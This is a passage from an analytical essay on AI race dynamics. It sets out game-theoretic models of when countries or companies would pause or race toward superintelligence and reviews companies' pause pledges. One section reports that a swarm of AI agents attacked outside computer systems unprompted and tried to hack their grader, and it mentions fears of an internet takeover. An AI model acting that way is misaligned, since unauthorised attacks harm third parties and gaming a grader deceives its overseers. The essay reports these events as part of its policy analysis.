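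With W = 1, two equal rivals each get 0.5 if both pause. A country that races alone gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. If its rival races, a country gets 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing too, so pausing is better only if C exceeds about 8.9. Above that level, reducing the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12% is worth giving up most of the chance of winning.

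Below 1.6, then, equal rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between they are in a stag hunt, as these payoffs for C = 3 show, with A's payoff first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **A races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

Here A should pause if it thinks B is more than about 48% likely to pause. That threshold rises to 79% if C is 2 and falls to 20% if C is 5.

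For unequal rivals, let L be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B now stand for (1 − s)/σ. The country should pause beside a pausing rival if:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

It should pause beside a racing rival if:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The leader and the follower have different values of L, so there are four thresholds. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they are:

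| Capability gap | Leader, if follower pauses | Leader, if follower races | Follower, if leader pauses | Follower, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | below 0 | below 0 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

These thresholds produce four situations, including three that Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony, Trust and Preemption. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Trust, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. In Preemption, both countries race. Preemption includes prisoner's dilemmas, but also other cases. When the gap is 0.1 and C is 2, for example, the leader would match a pause, but the follower races regardless, so the leader races too.

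The last situation is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. With a gap of 0.3, this happens if C is below 3.9. The leader is already 95% likely to win, so racing isn't worth the added danger. For the follower, racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. The follower therefore needs persuading to pause, though people usually worry that the leader will refuse.

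A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal rivals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty affects the second threshold more than the prize does. With W back at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, while halving it to 0.05 raises them to 2.2 and 53. With so little luck, a racer has a 95% chance of beating an equal rival that pauses. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ partly as doubt about whether anyone can build ASI, but their formula always produces a winner, so σ measures doubt about who will win.

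In this model, a country goes faster the more safety it gives up, so a higher risk from racing doesn't always encourage restraint. If the risk were 30% instead of 15%, the thresholds would be 0.6 and 21. Mutual restraint would be easier to sustain, but a country would be much less willing to hold back alone.

### What counts as a pause

The model's least realistic assumption is that after both countries pause, one of them still builds ASI, and does so safely. "Pausing" in the model therefore means continuing with full precautions, whereas a real pause would leave both countries in something like today's world. If they value that world at 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss, and a country racing alone is certain to win, the first threshold for equal rivals rises from 1.6 to 2.3. If they value it at 0.25, the threshold rises to 4.

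If a pause means that a country really stops, the second threshold disappears. That country cannot win, and its rival's ASI exposes it to the same 15% risk as a two-sided race would, so it does better to race too, however large C is. Under this stricter definition, the model still supports mutual restraint, but it no longer supports stopping alone unless two countries racing is more dangerous than one.

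*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, also assumes that nobody builds ASI after a mutual pause. In its model, the race is a stag hunt if the risk of losing control is high enough. That risk has to exceed 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. These thresholds don't depend on how much a country fears losing to its rival, because it won't lose to a rival that has stopped. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning very highly, since ASI could let them live almost indefinitely.

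Roussel and colleagues also assume that C is the same for both countries and that both know its value. Suppose one of two equal rivals thinks C is 1 and the other thinks it is 5. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would pause if the first did, but it expects the first to race, so it races too. The less worried country's belief determines whether both race, unless the other thinks C is above 8.9. What governments believe about C therefore matters more than its true value.

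Each country in the model also chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues expect restraint to end if safety research eventually reaches the point where a little more safety is worth less than being first. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that watch each other over time. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did. But if they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, where each holds out hoping the others will give up first.

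### Why RAND's model gives a different answer

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also models two equal countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

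Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title. If c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt.

The two models give similar thresholds for when a country should match its rival's restraint. With A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.18 from the case of equal rivals, the threshold in RAND's model is c = 0.32. If c is the expected loss from a 15% chance of catastrophe, that corresponds to a C of about 2.1, compared with 1.6 in Roussel and colleagues' model.

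RAND's model and the model by Roussel and colleagues give different answers about what a country should do when its rival races. In RAND's model, the country should always race too, however large c is. Both countries bear c in full whichever of them wins, so holding back makes no one safer and lowers the country's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends only on the winner's precautions. A careful country that beats a reckless one therefore prevents the catastrophe, and if C is large enough, that possibility is worth more than the better odds of winning that come from racing. This assumption, which explains the different answers, makes sense for a country that continues carefully, but RAND's result is the better guide for one that stops.

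*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about a "suicide region", in which countries race even though each expects to lose by it. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. Leader and follower both suffer the catastrophe, so the harm doesn't affect a country's choice between leading and following, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains. The conclusion about pauses is right if each country assumes that someone will build AGI. But the harm does matter when a country compares building with a world where nobody builds. In a stag hunt, an agreement can work by changing what each country expects the other to do, even if the payoffs stay the same.

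Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive and the countries collect ordinary returns from AI. Suppose accelerating alone is worth 0.2 more than restraint if AGI arrives, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. If p is 90%, the baseline pace is stable as long as its ordinary returns are at least 0.022 higher per round than those from accelerating alone. If p is 50%, they have to be at least 0.2 higher.

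Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is far away, provided that slower development brings better ordinary returns. That is doubtful, since faster development usually means better products sooner. But if each country responds to any acceleration by accelerating permanently, and AGI is distant enough, mutual restraint only has to bring better returns than mutual acceleration.

### Will the rival stop, and could anyone tell?

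Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States races despite the danger. It expects a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese ASI as bad as extinction, whether or not China controls it. A government that cares only about avoiding these outcomes therefore builds. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI to below 10%, the same government would do better to hold back, even though ASI was no more dangerous than before.

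*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no agreement could provide enough reassurance, because a pausing state would have to be confident that its rival's chance of cheating was "very close to zero". The models don't support a requirement that strict. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and pausing while the other races 0. A country should then pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 11%. Those payoffs are invented and favor restraint. If both countries really stop, and value today's world at 0.5 on Roussel and colleagues' scale, the required chance is 81% when C is 3 and 27% when C is 10. In a stag hunt, verification never has to be perfect, but it does have to be good if losing control is only moderately worse than losing the race.

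How well states could verify each other's restraint is disputed. The essay argues that a secret project could look exactly like ordinary or safety research until it crossed the threshold to artificial superintelligence (ASI), so evidence of cheating wouldn't build up as it does against a hidden nuclear programme. Katzke and Futerman reply that an ASI project would need enormous data centres, which other countries could see from outside, and that whistleblowers and auditors could add to the evidence. The essay grants that data centres and chip factories are much easier to check than software, but objects that limiting computing power is not the same as limiting capability. Katzke and Futerman partly agree, saying that control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread training across many sites. So the claim that states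 can't see whether others are holding back is weak while frontier training depends on huge data centres, and it will become stronger if that dependence fades.

Some states might not want to stop even if they could see their rivals stopping. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma by assumption, because the formula has no term for catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman make the opposite assumption, that states care about survival above all and don't seek supremacy for its own sake, which favours their conclusion just as strongly. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) shows how much depends on this choice. In Root's first model of the United States and China, each sabotages the other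 in equilibrium, but adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, and the United States races because it assumes China will never stop, that decision could give China a reason to race that it doesn't have now.

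## When competing companies would slow down without being told to

AI companies would also lose from a catastrophe, because if it ended the industry, it would end their profits. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

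### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). It can change speed at any time and immediately sees what its rival has done. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

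There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, λ, the yearly rate at which disaster occurs. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may jump as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, or grow with the distance beyond it.

Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. Racing makes a firm's profit grow at rate α, and its rival's racing makes that profit shrink at rate β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β.

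Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms go at full speed forever. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they have overshot the threshold slightly, they pause until safety catches up, and if they have overshot it by a lot, they keep racing. A firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader chooses its best response to that, which could be to pause immediately, extend its lead before pausing, or never pause.

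### What pacing is worth

A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year, grows at a steady rate and is discounted at a higher rate r is worth 1 divided by the difference between the two rates. A constant risk λ that the stream will end has the same effect as raising the discount rate from r to r + λ.

If both firms pace along the threshold, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard, so each firm is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]. If both race, each is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]. Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger:

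r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

The discount rate cancels, which leaves:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together, so they prefer pacing when the hazard they avoid is at least as large. If the hazard changes during the race, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values are easier to read if one of their time units is ten years. Then α is 20% a year, β is 10%, r is 30% and g is one half. Pacing together beats racing together if the hazard is above 5% a year. With a hazard of 9%, and with each firm fixing its speed forever, the values in years of current profit are:

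| What the firm and its rival do | Growth of the firm's profit | Hazard | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5% | 0 | 4.00 |
| Both race | 10% | 9% | 3.45 |
| The firm races, its rival paces | 15% | 9% | 4.17 |
| The firm paces, its rival races | 0% | 9% | 2.56 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The inequality gives the participation constraint, the condition under which each firm prefers slowing down together to racing together. Even when it holds, a firm can still gain by pulling ahead while its rival slows down.

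The rival's response can ensure compliance. If the rival starts racing as soon as the firm does, the firm gets 3.45 instead of 4.17, which is less than the 4.00 from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat can sustain permanent pacing for a much wider class of profit functions, provided the firms always prefer joint pacing to joint racing and the hazard is low enough for the threat to be believable.

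### Three levels of danger

A firm that speeds up alone from the safe pace adds (1 − g)α to its profit growth, which is 10 percentage points here. If its rival speeds up too, that takes away (1 − g)β, or 5 points. This gives two cut-offs, one for what the firms prefer jointly and one for what each prefers when it takes the other's speed as fixed. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem uses the same two cut-offs:

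- Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 5% and (1 − g)α, or 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing strategy is not.

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold. In the top range, a leader at the threshold prefers to pace for a while, even against a rival that never stops racing, because it values the safety more than the lead it loses.

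In the middle range, racing can continue although both firms would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader that is on the threshold and one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing, the rival draws level after two years, and then both race. The leader gains two safe years but loses its whole lead, and it ends up with 3.40 years of profit, compared with 3.45 from racing all along. It would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same after catching up. The choice between strategies is therefore a stag hunt, even though a single choice of permanent speeds would be a prisoner's dilemma.

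Pacing also has to start early enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, existing AI systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and profits stop growing. With a constant hazard of 9%, pausing is worth more than continuing to race only if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up. Firms that are further ahead of safety than that race forever, even if they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

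### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that follow the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cut-off falls from 5% to 2.5% and the upper one from 10% to 5%, and a constant hazard of 9% is enough to rule out the racing strategy.

Faster safety progress does less to end a race if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance beyond the threshold, because it also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can advance. Safety research is therefore a more reliable way to end a race when crossing the threshold brings sudden danger than when the danger builds gradually.

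Patience makes firms more likely to slow down only if the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate cancels, as in the inequality above. Fearon's finding that patient states bargain harder doesn't apply here, because the two firms are identical and have no terms to bargain over.

### Hidden models

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals may not know how far ahead a company is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A company that secretly starts racing builds a lead during this period, and keeps it after its rival notices and starts racing too.

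The paper's formula implies that pacing survives a lag of up to about ten and a half months if the hazard is 6%, and up to about six years if it is 9%. At 10% or more, pacing survives any lag, because a firm gains nothing by racing even if its rival never finds out. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but they show that openness matters most when firms only slightly prefer joint pacing to a race.

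Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by hosting evaluators from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. They may understate the problem, because in their model a hidden system creates no danger and earns nothing until its release. A real hidden system could escape control inside the company or speed up the company's research.

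More visibility isn't always better when firms doubt each other's willingness to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may never be willing to stop. In one of the paper's examples, racing brings disaster after one year on average. If firms take two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the paper's formulas imply that both race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, it is an equilibrium for both to stop immediately, and also for both to race forever. These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme.

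Suppose the firms put that chance at about 8%. They can still coordinate on stopping together if detection takes longer than about 2.3 years. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. Below about seven months, stopping becomes worthwhile again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make the firms less likely to stop, though only in this narrow range of trust.

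### More firms, and firms that disagree

At least half a dozen companies could matter to a real slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh argue that competitors will eventually stop, and their argument extends to any number of companies when stopping is permanent and instantly visible. Each company that stops knows that the others will see it and have the same reason to stop.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful that labs would slow down on their own. Gan models three labs that each choose once how much of their computing power to put into capability research. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The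 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the useful result is the comparison between racing and following the common rule.

In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because each bears a smaller share of the danger that its speed creates. If one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Each lab chooses only once, so none can make its restraint conditional on what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that conditional restraint sustains pacing. Their model is therefore the better guide to labs that watch each other closely, while Gan's is better for a lab that slows down unconditionally.

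Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research adds. Publishing findings goes further than revealing how capable a hidden model is, because rivals could use the findings to match the model. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late and leave out some research, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

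Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If one firm instead believes it is 9% and the other believes it is 4%, the second firm values joint racing at 4.17 and joint pacing at 4.00. It therefore races, and the first firm's threat to race doesn't deter it. As with the two countries in Roussel and colleagues' model, the less worried side can start a race that the other didn't want.

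Some company leaders say they are worried. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and similar warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Other prominent figures disagree, including the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development and countermeasures can keep the risks manageable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examines debates between experts, including LeCun, and finds that they mostly disagree about what AI will do and why, not about which outcomes are desirable. That leaves some hope that evidence could bring the firms' estimates closer together, though perhaps not before they have to choose how fast to develop AI.

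### Investors and the public

Development is free in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the firms never have to raise money. A real company that slowed down might lose funding to a rival that didn't. That would make it harder for the company to resume the race and weaken its threat to retaliate. Investors who want quick returns would also make a company less patient. An investor who owned shares in both firms would have the opposite influence, because they gain nothing when one takes business from the other.

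More seriously, the model leaves out the public's losses. A disaster costs the firms only their future profits. When the risk of disaster is 4% a year, both firms race, even though the chance of one within ten years is about one in three. If that disaster could kill everyone, hardly anyone outside the companies would accept the risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of the harm to society.

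Cooperation between firms doesn't guarantee safety either. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's own progress is profitable enough, there are equilibria in which two firms take turns racing, which exposes everyone to danger but earns both firms more than pacing would. Gan's common rule also leaves out losses beyond the labs, so the best pace for society could be even slower.

### Charging labs for working together

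A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they do to others. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* applies this idea to AI labs. A regulator would pair labs to share computing power, data and some discoveries, which would speed them up. The regulator would charge the labs for the added danger and spend the money on research into making AI safe. Despite the paper's title, the mechanism doesn't pay labs to slow down.

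The proposal builds on the "suicide region" model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which someone will deploy AGI and each lab decides whether to be first. Suppose that deployment costs 10, has an 80% chance of being safe, and does damage of 100 to each lab if it isn't. If AGI is safe, the leader gets 90% of its value and the follower gets 10%. When AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 8.4 and the follower 17.6, so each lab would rather deploy first. The suicide region is the range of AGI values from 15.6 to 41.7, where labs race to deploy even though the leader expects a loss.

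The matchmaker's safety research is meant to eliminate this region by raising what Fudenberg and Koh call g. In the example, the chance of safe deployment would have to rise from 80% to almost 99% before any lab's AGI became valuable enough to deploy, and the matchmaker's own deals would bring that moment closer.

Taking part is voluntary, so labs have to gain from it. Suppose a deal is worth a total of 10 to two labs, negotiating it directly would cost them 8, and the matchmaker charges them 6. If they split the gain evenly, each lab gains 2 through the matchmaker and 1 from a direct deal, so both use the matchmaker. The matchmaker would also exclude labs it caught going around it, which deters them if they expect enough future deals.

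However, the fee is supposed to equal the expected damage that the deal adds. If a deal raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the fee is 1 when the damage is 100, but 100 when the damage is 10,000. Labs would refuse to pay the larger fee and might deal with each other directly, so the scheme is least likely to attract them when the danger is greatest. According to the proposal, the gains from cooperation comfortably exceed any reasonable fee, but it doesn't show that this holds for a fee that covers a catastrophe.

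Some safety research also makes AI more capable. The proposal includes a proof that if too much of the funded work does this, the fund can't win its race against the leading lab, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. The fund would support only projects that score low on a measure of this overlap, but according to the proposal, there is no agreed test for some important research, such as work on what happens inside models.

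The mechanism also assumes that a willing and trusted regulator already exists. Someone has to found the matchmaker, and labs have to trust it with sensitive information about their computing power, data and research. It does not need the power to compel labs, which the proposal criticises rival schemes for relying on. But it does have to estimate how much each deal adds to the danger, and there is no standard method for doing so. Participants would vote on the fee and on how to spend the money, or delegate their votes to experts, so the labs that pay the fee would help to set it and would have a reason to keep it low. The proposal acknowledges that a government could also finance its own labs to ignore the matchmaker.

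*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests sharing the prize instead, along with legal liability for unsafe deployment. In the example, giving the follower 40% of AGI's value would eliminate the suicide region without any safety research, because coming second would be less bad. Gan's results also support this approach. When racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, provided this is the first change made. When the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. Labs might accept such a bargain while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would later have to hand over a fortune, possibly to a rival that couldn't force it to pay.

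## What AI companies have pledged, and on what conditions

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both limit their pace without a government if each prefers that to both racing and can see what the other is doing. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said that they would like the industry to slow down. Such a statement is better evidence that a company means it if the company could lose more by making it. A company that slows down unilaterally takes a loss whatever its rivals do, while one that offers to slow down if its rivals do may never have to slow down. A company that supports a law binding everyone loses something only if the law passes, and its competitors may lose more.

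### An offer that depends on everyone else

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It says that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. If developers could verify each other's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay says this would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It adds that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, which is a stronger position than the essay takes.

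A company risks little by making an offer like this, because one refusal voids it. Suppose a company doesn't want a pause, would lose 100 units of value from one, and offers to join if five rivals all agree. If it thinks each rival is equally likely to accept or refuse, and that they decide independently, it has a 1 in 32 chance of having to keep its word. Its expected loss is then about 3 units, so it gains by making the offer if the goodwill is worth more than that. If it is certain that one rival will refuse, its expected loss is zero. If three acceptances out of five were enough, the chance would rise to one half and the expected loss to 50 units, so an insincere company would be much less likely to make the offer. But up to two rivals could then keep developing frontier AI during the pause.

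A sincere company might well make the same offer, since in a stag hunt holding back makes sense only if others do too. So we can't tell from the June offer which kind of company Anthropic is. Better evidence would be how much it spends on the missing verification systems, which Favaro and Clark promise the company will help build.

They also write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but their own offer specifies none of these. To make the offer binding, Anthropic would have to name a trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities, and an auditor with the authority to declare that the trigger has occurred. It would also need a deadline for stopping after the auditor rules, because otherwise a company could keep training while it discussed the details indefinitely.

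On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to measure, but later training can make a model better at practical tasks without making it better at predicting text, so the limits would have to use other tests too. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

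Some companies have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to a rival. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Both companies attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging any such change. Even so, under clauses like these, one careless developer can lead others to weaken their own precautions.

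Anthropic might not want a full pause even if everyone joined. In a November essay, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. The AI blogger Zvi, who had welcomed employees' support for pacing in July in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, responded by asking Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If the benefits alone are enough for Amodei to reject one, Anthropic would not agree to an indefinite pause however many rivals did, though it might still accept a slower pace or a short pause.

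### Employees ask for tools, and Amodei proposes three steps

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives, and the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which did not commit anyone to using the tools.

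Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

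The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, inspect its training methods and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

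Anthropic committed only to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, and Altman said that OpenAI would adopt that step too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call to pace frontier development but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also supported the idea, while Trump and China rejected it.

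Musk's reply is the most informative of the three because he distinguishes slowing research from delaying products. A company that only delays products gives up revenue but keeps its competitive position, and its most dangerous systems may be the ones it hasn't released. If xAI counts as a developer near the frontier and Musk is right about research, the condition in Anthropic's June offer will not be met.

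OpenAI's promise of evaluators gives some support to what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He says this happens through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His account is also more convincing for practices that require little sacrifice than for giving up months of progress.

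Outside evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping to any later deal, but so far their access seems to have been incomplete. Zvi writes that companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

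### What companies have done alone

OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost". It did so without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This suggests that a leading company will sometimes stop frontier work without waiting for others. But OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked outside systems, so it may have been protecting itself from another embarrassing and expensive failure. A company with that motive might not stop before something had gone wrong.

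No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). He said he would extend it if progress was too slow. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

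Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week wait would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is paused. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

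If the two-to-three-day estimate is roughly right, Anthropic also loses little of its research lead from the pretraining delay, even if its next product arrives six weeks late. The delay is then weak evidence that the company would accept a slowdown large enough to matter. Anthropic gave up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said had probably used up much of a lead of several months. But that decision delayed the model's release, not the research behind it.

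Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts. A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases came after Hassabis had expressed support for pacing but before Amodei's essay announced Anthropic's delay, so they can't have been a response to that delay. Anthropic also released new models in September and November. Endorsing a slower pace didn't stop either company from selling new models, but the releases don't show how fast either was moving internally, because a release mostly reflects training done months earlier.

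Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. One partial check is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something. The prospectus said the purpose was to protect the model from theft, which a company would want for commercial reasons anyway.

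### Whether share listings make restraint harder

Evidence is mixed so far on whether impatient investors make a slowdown more expensive. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors clearly didn't panic, but index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Their reaction to a six-week postponement is also a poor guide to how they would react to a year without a new model.

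Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may want growth as much as public shareholders do.

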